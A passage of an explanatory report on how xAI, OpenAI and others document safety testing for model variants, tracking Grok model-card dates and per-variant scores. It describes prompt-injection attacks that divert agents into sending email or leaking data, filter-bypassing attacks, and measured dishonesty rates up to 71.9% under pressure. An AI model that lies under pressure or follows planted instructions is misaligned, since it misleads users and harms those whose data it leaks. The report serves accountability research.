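# How xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other AI developers document the variants of their models

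## What is a model variant, and which documents describe its safety?

AI developers usually release language models in families. A model family is a set of models under one name and generation, such as xAI's Grok 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3. The most capable or most prominent member is the flagship. The others are variants, which differ from the flagship in size, training, mode, date or intended use. Developers often publish some account of how they tested a new model for safety, such as whether it will help someone build a weapon or whether an attacker can hijack it with instructions hidden in a web page. They usually publish this account for the flagship first, so someone on a free plan, or a company that buys the cheapest edition, may be using a model that the account does not cover.

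### How developers make variants

The simplest way to make variants is to train one design at several sizes. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. A model with fewer of them costs less to run and answers faster, but is usually less capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists six labels in one family: a fast main model, a slower thinking model, a mini version of each, an even smaller nano version for software developers, and a pro version. In ChatGPT, a router (a program that picks a model for each request) chooses between the fast model and the thinking model, and the mini versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit, so a user can get answers from several variants without choosing any of them.

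A developer can also use a large model to train a small one. In distillation, the developer has the large model answer many prompts, then trains the small model to reproduce those answers. The small model gains much of the large model's skill. Whether it also refuses dangerous requests depends on which answers the developer put in the training set.

Coding editions commonly come from further training: the developer takes a finished general model and keeps training it on one kind of work.

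Other variants need no new training. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and many developers let the customer set how long that chain may be. AWS's *Grok 4.3*, a catalogue page from Amazon's cloud business, lists four values for this setting (none, low, medium and high). "None" switches reasoning off, so one product name covers the model both with and without reasoning. A developer can also run several attempts or several agents on the same problem at once and combine their work into one answer. OpenAI calls its version "parallel test time compute", and the pro model in the GPT-5 family is the thinking model run with that setting.

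Quantisation stores each of a model's weights at lower precision. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, so the quantised version may fit on a machine that is too small for the original. The rounding changes every weight slightly, which can change the model's answers. If a developer has released open weights (parameters that anyone can download, run and modify), anyone can make a quantised copy and share it.

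The easiest variant to miss is the dated update, where the developer replaces the model but keeps the name. In 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, found that it flattered users, and rolled it back, all under the name GPT-4o. Such updates also affect published test results. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for models already on the market come from the latest versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores it published at launch.

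### Cards, addenda and other documents

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposing that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They suggested nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The model details were to include the version and how it differs from previous versions, so the proposal covered variants from the start. But they were mainly worried about failures that users could not foresee. Commercial face detectors had failed on darker-skinned women, and nobody outside the companies could have known before using them. The two sample cards describe a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, with error rates broken down by group. None of the nine sections is about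 dangerous capabilities, and the proposal left developers free to tailor the form.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,000 model cards. According to the summary in *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, it found that their quality varied a great deal and that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

A system card is longer and describes a model as deployed, including the filters, monitoring and account rules around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which is typical of the company's recent ones, gives test results on disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) and instructions planted in the output of tools. It also grades the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research against the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on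 severe risks. A grade of "High" leads to extra safeguards. The card includes findings from two outside evaluators, Irregular and Apollo Research. Some developers use "model card" and "system card" interchangeably.

An addendum is a short document that extends an existing card to a new variant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards, which are "largely the same", so a reader needs both documents. OpenAI sometimes adds an appendix to a related model's card instead. It once published a card in two stages. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, when only a small group of trusted partners had the models, and the full card followed on 9 July.

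Technical reports and release notes matter for families that have no card. A technical report is a research paper on how the developer built the model and how it scores on benchmarks. It may cover safety in a chapter or a paragraph, or not at all. A release note announces the model, usually with prices, new features and a few scores, and sometimes with a link to a card.

None of these labels guarantees what a document contains. For example, the AWS page on Grok 4.3 has "model-card" in its web address but contains no safety results. It gives the launch date on Amazon's service (15 June 2026), the price ($1.25 per million tokens of input, a token being a fragment of a word), the regions that offer the model, and sample code. The text under its "limitations" heading is about reasoning settings and default parameters. The index page, AWS's *xAI*, gives one line each to Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6.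 These pages are specification sheets, useful to programmers, but they are Amazon's and don't show what xAI publishes in its own Grok cards.

OpenAI is a useful comparison for other developers because it documents so much. On 24 November 2026, the front page of its *Deployment safety* site listed addenda for single variants, including GPT-6.1 Terra and one dated update of GPT-6 Luna. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March 2026, the accompanying card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking and did not mention Pro. The launch page, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, gives scores for Pro, but they measure ability rather than safety: 89.3% against 82.7% for the standard model on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and 38.0% against 27.1% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Twelve days later, OpenAI released the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and added an appendix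 on it to the card, but still nothing on Pro, the strongest model in the family. Since OpenAI is one of the most closely watched laboratories, gaps at other developers are not very surprising.

### Five questions to ask about any variant

1. **Is there a document?** A card, an addendum, an appendix to a sibling's card or a chapter of a technical report all count.
2. **Does it contain safety results?** A safety result is the measured outcome of a test for harm or misbehaviour. A coding score isn't one, and neither is a paragraph about the company's commitment to safety. Amazon's Grok pages fail here.
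3. **Does it cover the variant by name?** This has to be checked test by test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. On resistance to instructions planted in search results and tool outputs it has a score for each (0.910, 0.946 and 0.897, where higher is better). For its forecast of how often the model will produce disallowed content in real use, OpenAI tested Sol only.
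4. **Did anyone test the checkpoint that the developer released?** A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, and testers often get an early one. Irregular and Apollo Research had a "near-final, representative" version of GPT-5.4. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints for biological risk. They differed slightly from the deployed model, and SecureBio planned to run the tests again.
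5. **How long after launch did the results appear?** The documentation lag is the number of days between public availability and the first published safety results. The date at the top of a card won't always settle it, because cards grow. OpenAI added results from an automated attacker to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, 25 days after publishing it.

The GPT-5.4 family shows how far the answers can differ between siblings.

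| | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | System card | Appendix to the Thinking card | None of its own |
| Safety results | Yes | Yes, on fewer tests | None published at launch |
| Covered by name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Released checkpoint tested | Final checkpoints for AI self-improvement; near-final for outside testers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lag | 0 days | 0 days | No results to date it from |

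People often confuse three findings: that no document exists, that a document exists but has no safety results, and that a document appeared only after launch. These have different remedies. A developer that has published no safety results needs to run tests or publish the results it has, while a developer that published its model card three weeks after launch may have done all the work and only delayed publication.

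### How to show that a document is missing

Showing that a model has no card requires searching the places where developers publish such documents: the company's own site, including the launch page and any safety pages; the repository that holds the weights, if they are open; the technical paper and its appendices; and the cards of sibling models. Someone looking for a card titled "GPT-6 Luna", for example, could miss the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The change log dates that appendix to 22 September, nearly three weeks after the card itself, so a search on the 21st would not have found it. A claim that no card exists should therefore include the date of the check. A fruitless search shows only that the developer had published nothing in those places by that date, and it doesn't show what the developer tested in private.

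One such claim, about GPT-5.4 Pro, needed correction, but much of it held up. Parv Mahajan and a co-author had accidentally run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed that Pro did much better. They looked for OpenAI's own safety figures for Pro and found none. When GPT-5.4 Pro came out, their post on the forum LessWrong, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), reported that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations.

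Commenters soon pointed to explanations from OpenAI that the post had missed. OpenAI had referred users of an earlier model, o3-pro, to the o3 card because the two share the same underlying model. In the GPT-5 card, it had called its results for the thinking model "strong proxies" for the pro setting and said it had not rerun the tests. (Whether one model's results can stand in for a related model's is a separate dispute.) Another reader thought the phrase "no system card" would mislead people who didn't know that GPT-5.4 Thinking had one. The authors apologised for not searching harder and edited the post.

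They kept their recommendations, and I think a fair reader has to grant them the main point.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested the pro setting separately, because the extra computation can raise scores and the model was already close to the High threshold. The GPT-5.4 card neither reports a separate test of Pro nor explains why OpenAI thought one unnecessary. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made the same complaint about o3-pro in a remark quoted under the post, saying that if the company skipped a full assessment because it expected little difference, "they should just say that".

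In the card for its next model, GPT-5.5, published on 23 April 2026, OpenAI names GPT-5.5 Pro, treats the standard model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where the setting could change the risk. On a set of biochemistry problems, Pro scored 39.26% and the standard model 32.32%. The gap was well short of the 30-point jump over GPT-5.4 Thinking that OpenAI had set in advance as grounds for further investigation. So OpenAI published safety results for the Pro versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but not for GPT-5.4 Pro when it launched seven weeks before the GPT-5.5 card.

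Press reports can leave out all of this. On 8 March 2026 the news site gentic.news published *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm*, which is labelled "AI-Generated" and "Single Source". Its only source was the LessWrong post, so anyone who took the article as independent confirmation would have counted the same claim twice.

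## When did xAI publish safety results for each Grok model?

xAI makes Grok, a family of models that people use in Grok's own apps, on the social network X, and through an API (the interface that lets other software call a model). Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Its cards since July 2026 carry the trading name SpaceXAI, and its developer pages now use SpaceXSI, but it is the same company throughout.

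Between August 2025 and August 2026, xAI published cards with safety results for seven Grok models. Some came out on launch day, and one came out six weeks later. Searches in early December 2026 found no card from xAI for Grok 4.3, its flagship model in spring 2026.

| Model | Public launch | Card | Lag | Variants with safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini | 3 April 2025 (API) | None by July 2025 | – | – |
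| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | API and web versions; not Heavy |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Date unclear | 26 August 2025 | Unknown | Single model |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 0 days | With and without reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 16 days at most | With and without reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 November 2025 | Unsettled | – | – |
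| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta); 10 March (API) | 7 April 2026 | 49 or 28 days | Single-agent; multi-agent on some tests |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 April 2026 (beta) | None found | – | – |
| Grok Build 0.1 | 19 May 2026 (early access) | Unsettled | – | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026, revised 20 July | 6 days | "High" reasoning setting |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 0 days | "High" reasoning setting |
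| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Unsettled | – | – |

Most of the launch dates come from SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, a log of changes to the API, last updated on 13 November 2026. It has no entry for Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast or Grok 4.3, and it lists no new language model after Grok 4.7. The card dates are the ones printed on the cards, though a file could have gone online on a different day. "Unsettled" means that no card is known but one may well exist. xAI publishes its cards as separate PDF files, on two servers so far, and the release notes don't mention them.

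The lag between a model's release and its safety results has risen and fallen. It fell from 42 days to zero between July and September 2025, then rose to at least 28 days for Grok 4.20, and the next flagship seems to have had no model card. In the summer of 2026 the lag fell to six days and then to zero, but it is uncertain again for Grok 4.7. Other developers usually put their flagships first, but xAI published results on release day for the cheap Grok 4 Fast, while users of Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 waited weeks.

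### Grok 4 and the criticism of July 2025

Musk unveiled Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes a presentation of benchmark scores, an advanced maths problem and a World Series prediction. xAI published no model card at the launch and still had not published one eight days later, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed or would be published.

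Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival laboratory Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and a break with what other major laboratories do. Nolan points out that Google and OpenAI had also released models that year before publishing their cards, but that most laboratories had at least published something about their strongest models.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was false that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" (tests of whether a model could help with tasks such as making weapons or hacking), but he gave no results. He addressed the charge that xAI never tested Grok 4, but people outside the company still couldn't tell what Marks had wondered, which was which tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

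Meanwhile, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects such as Israel and Palestine. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about an earlier Grok that had called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. xAI said it had changed the model's prompts in response.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August. It has a section on biology, chemistry and hacking, which are the sort of tests Hendrycks had described, so his account looks plausible. But xAI does not state in it when it ran the tests. It reports on the versions "now available to our customers", meaning the August versions, and by then it had rewritten the prompts. That matters because xAI also found that adding its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) sharply reduced both deception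 and political bias. The card is therefore decent evidence about Grok 4 in late August and weak evidence about the model people were using in July.

The card also doesn't mention Grok 4 Heavy, the version that has several agents work on one question. It gives results for the API and web versions of Grok 4. Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* reports xAI's claim that Heavy was the first to score 50% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

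xAI published less about the safety of Grok 3. Nolan wrote that xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without publicly disclosed safety testing. Grok 3 mini appears in the Grok 4 card only as the opponent in a persuasion game, in which Grok 4 tries to trick it into saying a codeword. The only safety information about the older models is xAI's statement that previous generations had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and that injected instructions could hijack them. xAI gave no figures and made the statement six weeks after Grok 4 went on sale.

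### Three more cards in 2025

xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a small, fast programming model, six days after the Grok 4 card. In this card, xAI does state that it tested the model before release. It ran the refusal and honesty tests on the final checkpoint and the tests of dangerous knowledge on a slightly earlier one. It dropped the Grok 4 tests for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). The lag between the model's launch and the card is unknown because neither the card nor the release notes gives a launch date.

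xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) came out on the day of the launch. It gives separate refusal and honesty results for the model with reasoning switched on and off, all from a near-final checkpoint. xAI seems to have put it together quickly from older text, since one sentence describes how the company trains "Grok 4 Code", a different model.

xAI published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on November 17. The company had quietly begun rolling out the model to users earlier that month, so nobody could have used it for more than 16 days without a card. This card also covers both modes, but its tests of dangerous knowledge use only the reasoning mode.

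The Grok 4.1 card also reports an error in the earlier cards. In the Grok 4 card, xAI had described a refusal test of thousands of harmful requests in six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI noticed that the results in previous cards came from the English requests alone, so Grok 4's near-perfect refusal scores did not cover requests in Russian, Arabic or Chinese. The Grok 4.1 card includes multilingual results for Grok 4.1 but no corrected ones for the older models.

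Two days later xAI launched Grok 4.1 Fast for software developers, in one version with reasoning and one without. The Grok 4.1 card doesn't mention it, and Grok 4.1 itself was then available only in the consumer apps, so businesses building on the API were getting a model the new card didn't cover. According to the launch post, *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025), xAI trained the model in simulated environments to use tools across dozens of domains, including customer support. An agent like this reads a lot of text written by strangers, so a buyer would want to know how well it resists instructions planted in that text. The post gives benchmark scores and prices, but its closest thing to a safety result is the claim that Grok 4.1 Fast makes things up half as often as Grok 4 Fast did.

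Microsoft's model catalogue refers to an xAI card for Grok 4.1 Fast, so one may exist after all. The question is now mostly historical because *xAI models*, an independent list of Grok editions, marks both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast as retired.

### Grok 4.20, a question in court and Grok 4.3

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came out 28 days after the model reached the API on 10 March 2026, the date given in the release notes. *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*, a post on a minor news site, reports that a beta was already running by 17 February. This is a weak source, but if its date is right, the lag was 49 days, longer than for Grok 4.

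xAI tested the multi-agent edition of Grok 4.20 on some measures, though it had not tested Grok 4 Heavy, the multi-agent edition of Grok 4. The results for hijacking, dishonesty and dangerous knowledge are for the single agent. The card has no separate results for Grok 4.20 without reasoning, which *xAI models* lists as active. xAI had covered that mode for both Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1.

In court that same April, Musk was asked whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card". He smiled and wondered why a safety card would be a card. His company, xAI, had published five such documents by then, but it titles them "model card" or "system card", never "safety card", so the phrase may have been new to him. The exchange still suggests that he had not given these documents much thought.

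Grok 4.3 is the clearest gap in the table. A beta appeared in the apps without an announcement on 17 April 2026, ten days after the Grok 4.20 card, according to Chatly's *A Silent Drop From xAI* (2026). At first, only subscribers paying $300 a month could use it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle later began offering it. Google Cloud describes it as xAI's "latest flagship model" on its Grok 4.3 page, which gives a release date of 27 May.

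Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.3* describes an improved architecture compared with Grok 4.20, so Grok 4.3 is not just Grok 4.20 under a new number. The Grok 4.20 card therefore can't be assumed to substitute for the missing Grok 4.3 card.

It is unclear whether xAI wrote a model card for Grok 4.3. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model refers readers to "the xAI Grok 4.3 model card" for details of the risks and safeguards. The page's description of the model matches the first sentence of the Grok 4.20 card almost word for word, apart from the version number and the added word "productivity". xAI may have adapted the Grok 4.20 text into a Grok 4.3 card, as it had reused text before, and given it to Microsoft without making it easy to find. Or someone may have adapted the Grok 4.20 wording for the catalogue and assumed that a card would follow. Either way, customers who look for the card Microsoft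 mentions won't easily find one, and the AWS specification sheet is not a substitute.

xAI did go on to publish numbers for Grok 4.3, as a point of comparison in the cards for its next two models. They measure coding, office work and AI research. None of them measures refusals, honesty or resistance to attack.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* lists it as available that day in the coding tools Grok Build and Cursor and from the company's developer console, but not in the European Union. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gives 9 July as the public date and mentions an earlier beta test, so the six-day lag in the table could be five days for some users and longer for the testers.

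Park (2026) wrote in the Forkast article *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that the company had released the model with no model card, no system card and "no safety benchmarks of any kind". This was true for six days, until SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July. The card reports results on hacking, biology, jailbreaks, refusals, self-harm and honesty, mostly from the final deployed checkpoint. According to the release notes, Grok 4.5 became available in the EU on 17 July, after the card was published. On 10 September the Forkast article was still online and uncorrected, with a headline about the missing card.

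On 20 July xAI replaced the first version of the card with a revision that doesn't list its changes, so readers have to compare the two line by line. One change affects how to interpret a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge. The first version described the test as run with the model's safeguards on. The revision describes that whole group of tests as run with safeguards off unless otherwise stated, yet the scores are identical. A high score with safeguards on would mean that the public product gives users that knowledge, whereas with them off it shows only that the underlying model has it. Presumably the revision corrected a wrong description, but it doesn't mention the correction.

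The revision also appears to have introduced a copying mistake. Grok 4.5's score on a web search test dropped from 85.3% to 38.4%, the same as its score on an unrelated database test a page earlier. The next model's card lists Grok 4.5's web search score as 85.3% again. The mistake affects a measure of ability and harms nobody, but it is a reason to check which version of a card someone is quoting.

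SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model launched. A day later, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that the model had shipped "for the second consecutive release without a model card". This may have been briefly true of Grok 4.6, if its card went online some hours after the model. Grok 4.5 had no card on its launch day, but one had been available for a month when the article appeared. Forkast may have meant only that the card was missing at launch, but more likely it didn't check again.

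xAI revised this card too, on 17 August, and this time it added a change log. Among other things it corrected the results of an in-house hacking test, the self-harm test and the honesty test. So for five days the published figures on three safety tests were wrong. The log doesn't record what they had been, which means that a reader of the revised card can't tell whether the errors had flattered the model. Still, announcing a correction is a good deal better than the silent swap in July.

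The Grok 4.6 card also reports Grok 4.5 results on several tests missing from the Grok 4.5 card, including one on exploiting flaws in real web applications. xAI published these results 35 days after Grok 4.5 went on sale, compared with six days for those in the model's own card.

Every safety result for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 comes from the model at its default "high" reasoning setting. Customers can also choose "low" or "medium", or "xhigh" for Grok 4.6. The Grok 4.6 card reports some coding and engineering scores at "xhigh", but no safety results at that setting.

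### Grok 4.7, Grok Build and the models that make pictures and speech

Grok 4.7 reached the API on 21 September 2026. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the launch for the news site SiliconANGLE. Its headline suggests that xAI discussed safety that day, but a new safeguard is not a test result. No card for Grok 4.7 had turned up by early December, though one may exist, since its two predecessors had cards within a week.

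The word "Fast" has meant different things in Grok model names. Grok 4 Fast was a separate model and needed its own tests. According to SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 Fast is the same model as Grok 4.7, sold at twice the standard price and only inside Cursor and Grok Build, so a model card for one should also cover the other.

"Grok Build" is worse, because it refers to two things. One is a coding tool that has been in beta since 14 May 2026 and runs whichever model xAI sets as the default. The other is Grok Build 0.1, a model that xAI trained for coding and opened to early users five days later. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI states that its results on refusals "also apply to Grok Build". This almost certainly refers to the tool, because the same card names Grok 4.5 as the tool's default model. A hurried reader could think the results also cover Grok Build 0.1, which neither the Grok 4.5 card nor the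 Grok 4.6 card mentions.

All seven cards cover models that write text. xAI also sells models that generate images, video and speech, and since May 2026 it has let customers clone a voice from a short recording. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI mentions that the model can call on Grok Imagine, its image generator, but reports no tests of the images. It is unclear whether xAI has published safety results for its image, video and speech models elsewhere.

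The model a customer uses can also change without the customer doing anything. On 14 October 2026, SpaceXSI pointed the label "grok-voice-latest" at the new Grok Voice 3.0, which moved every application using that label to the new model. On 2 November it retired an image model and began answering requests for it with a cheaper setting of a newer one, so even customers who had read about the old model would then have been using a different one.

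## What do the Grok cards reveal about differences between variants?

Variants of Grok can score very differently on the same safety test, and the less capable model isn't always the safer one. Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's small programming model from August 2025, scored far lower than Grok 4 on tests of dangerous biology, where a lower score is safer. But in other tests, attackers hijacked it more than ten times as often as Grok 4, and it was dishonest on 72% of questions, compared with 43% for Grok 4. xAI had set itself a limit of 50% on that honesty test six days before the date on Grok Code Fast 1's card.

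xAI ran most of these tests itself and changed several of them between cards, so some comparisons are sound and others are not.

### How the tests work

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests whether a model stays honest under pressure. As xAI describes it in the Grok 4 card, the test has 1,000 questions and three steps. The tester first puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral conversation to learn what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure.

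If a model has a dishonesty rate of 43%, the other 57% can include refusals, evasive answers and questions on which the model had no consistent belief, along with honest answers. Grok 2, for example, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI nonetheless defines an "honesty score" as one minus the dishonesty rate, which counts refusals and evasive answers as honest.

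AgentDojo and AgentHarm both test models as agents, which use tools and take several steps towards a goal. In AgentDojo the model has a legitimate task, and an attacker plants instructions to divert it, for example into sending an email or leaking private data. The score is the share of attacks that succeed. In AgentHarm the user openly asks for something malicious, such as fraud or harassment, and the score is how often the model complies. AgentHarm also has a version with jailbreaks, but xAI reports results only for the version without them.

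BioLP-Bench measures skill rather than behaviour. The model reads an ordinary laboratory protocol that has been altered with some harmless changes and one mistake that would make the experiment fail, and it has to find the mistake. Human experts score 38.4%. xAI treats the test as a sign of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a low score is reassuring.

### Scores for each variant

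xAI prints some of these scores as fractions and others as percentages, sometimes within one card. The table uses percentages throughout, except for political bias, which xAI scores from 0 to 1. A dash means that the model's card has no score.

| Model and mode | MASK dishonesty | AgentDojo attack success | AgentHarm answer rate | Soft political bias | BioLP-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
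| Grok 4 (API) | 43% | 2% | 14% | 0.36 | 47% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 26.9% | 17.0% | – | 19.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 47% | 0% | 8% | 0.79 | 39.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 63% | 3% | 10% | 0.89 | – |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 49% | 5% | 14% | – | 37% |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 46% | 1% | 4% | – | – |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% (modified MASK) | 33% | 30% | – | – |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | – | – | – | – | – |
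| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% (MASK-Rectified) | – | – | – (a different test) | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% (MASK-Rectified) | – | – | – | – |

Switching off reasoning changed the scores, but not in a consistent direction. Without reasoning, Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate rose from 47% to 63%, and the model did slightly worse on both agent tests. xAI therefore advised developers who care about truthfulness to keep reasoning on. Two months later, the results for Grok 4.1 did not support that advice. Without reasoning, fewer AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1, and it complied with 4% of AgentHarm's requests instead of 14%. Its dishonesty rate was also three points lower, but on 1,000 questions that gap could be chance.

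The largest change in political bias was between Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper variant. xAI's test uses mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model judges whether the two answers differ in sentiment, giving 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some and 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. An average of 0.89 means at least 78% of the pairs scored 1.

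xAI prints these figures without comment and without Grok 4's score beside them. The questions may have changed between the two cards, since xAI describes the test a little differently in each. But if they didn't, people who moved to the cheaper model got a much more slanted one.

The Grok 4 row covers only the API version. The version in Grok's apps and website, which ordinary users talked to, has no score on MASK, AgentDojo, AgentHarm or political bias. Where xAI tested both versions, the results weren't always close. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the web version scored 71% and the API version 60%. xAI doesn't explain the difference.

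### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

In the Grok Code Fast 1 card, xAI concludes that the model "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control" because it has had safety training and is weaker than Grok 4 at everything that could help with weapons or hacking.

The second reason is well supported. Grok Code Fast 1 scored lower than Grok 4 on all six tests of this kind. On BioLP-Bench it found 19.9% of the mistakes, against Grok 4's 47%. It scored 28.7% on the virology test, below Grok 4's 60% but still above human experts' 22.1%. It solved 22.5% of a set of hacking challenges, about half of Grok 4's 43%. It also answered none of the plainly harmful requests in xAI's refusal test. So it probably did add little to the risk that someone would use an AI model to make a weapon.

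xAI lists a tendency to deceive among the things that make humans more likely to lose control of an AI system, a risk it calls "loss of control". Knowing less virology doesn't make a model more honest, and Grok Code Fast 1's dishonesty rate was 71.9%.

The hijacking score is also worrying because a coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a user's project, so an attacker who plants instructions in a file may be able to do real damage. More than a quarter of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against Grok Code Fast 1, yet xAI reports "robustness to prompt injections". The same sentence appears word for word in the Grok 4 card, where the success rate was 2%.

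xAI does acknowledge that the dishonesty rate was higher than Grok 4's. Its suggested cause is the safety training, which taught the model to answer anything that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. Telling a tourist about mammoths isn't prohibited, so a model trained this way might simply play the part it has been given.

xAI then gives its reason for releasing the model anyway: it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". This is a weak argument. Earlier in the same card, xAI explains that it ran Grok 4's general tests on the coding model precisely because people can use it for ordinary chat. Honesty also matters to programmers, who need to know whether an agent really fixed the bug it reports having fixed. MASK doesn't measure that directly, which is a point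 in xAI's favour, but the card has no other test that does.

The bigger problem was that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's own limit on dishonesty by nearly 22 percentage points. In its *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set out "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", and the criterion for loss of control was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". It made no exception for coding models, models with weak capabilities or models that few people will use for chat. The Grok Code Fast 1 card mentions neither the limit nor the framework.

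Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed this out. He rejected xAI's reasoning, arguing that the limit applies to any deployed model, whatever its purpose. He also questioned how an account of losing control over AI could leave out coding agents. The technology news site The Information reported the breach that autumn and quoted him as saying that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". That is a little unfair, because xAI published the 71.9% figure in a public document and discussed it. But someone who read only the card would not have learned that xAI had a limit or that the model exceeded it.

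xAI had one possible defence. In the last section of the framework, xAI allows that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example is a model with strong hacking skills that it releases only to trusted defenders. Releasing a dishonest coding model to the public is rather different, but the clause is vague enough that xAI could have tried to use it. It didn't, at least in the card. On the plain wording of the limit, the critics are right.

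The critics did not argue that a MASK result of 71.9% made the model dangerous. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that "MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a capable model pursues goals of its own. A model that plays a zoo's marketing assistant too eagerly is putting helpfulness ahead of honesty, and a scheming model could behave perfectly on the test. In Stein-Perlman's view, xAI had chosen a poor test and an absurdly high limit of 50%, then failed to keep to that limit for even a week. When he reposted the criticism a week after first publishing it, xAI had not replied.

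The framework had a second numerical limit, which is harder to check. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Grok Code Fast 1 card has no score for this. The closest figures are in the Grok 4.1 card, which reports tests of the filter that screens questions before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the questions came with an attack meant to fool the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. The model might still have refused some of the questions the filter missed, so these figures aren't clear evidence of a breach. xAI never specified whether the limit covered questions with attacks.

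### Did Grok 4 Fast exceed the limit too?

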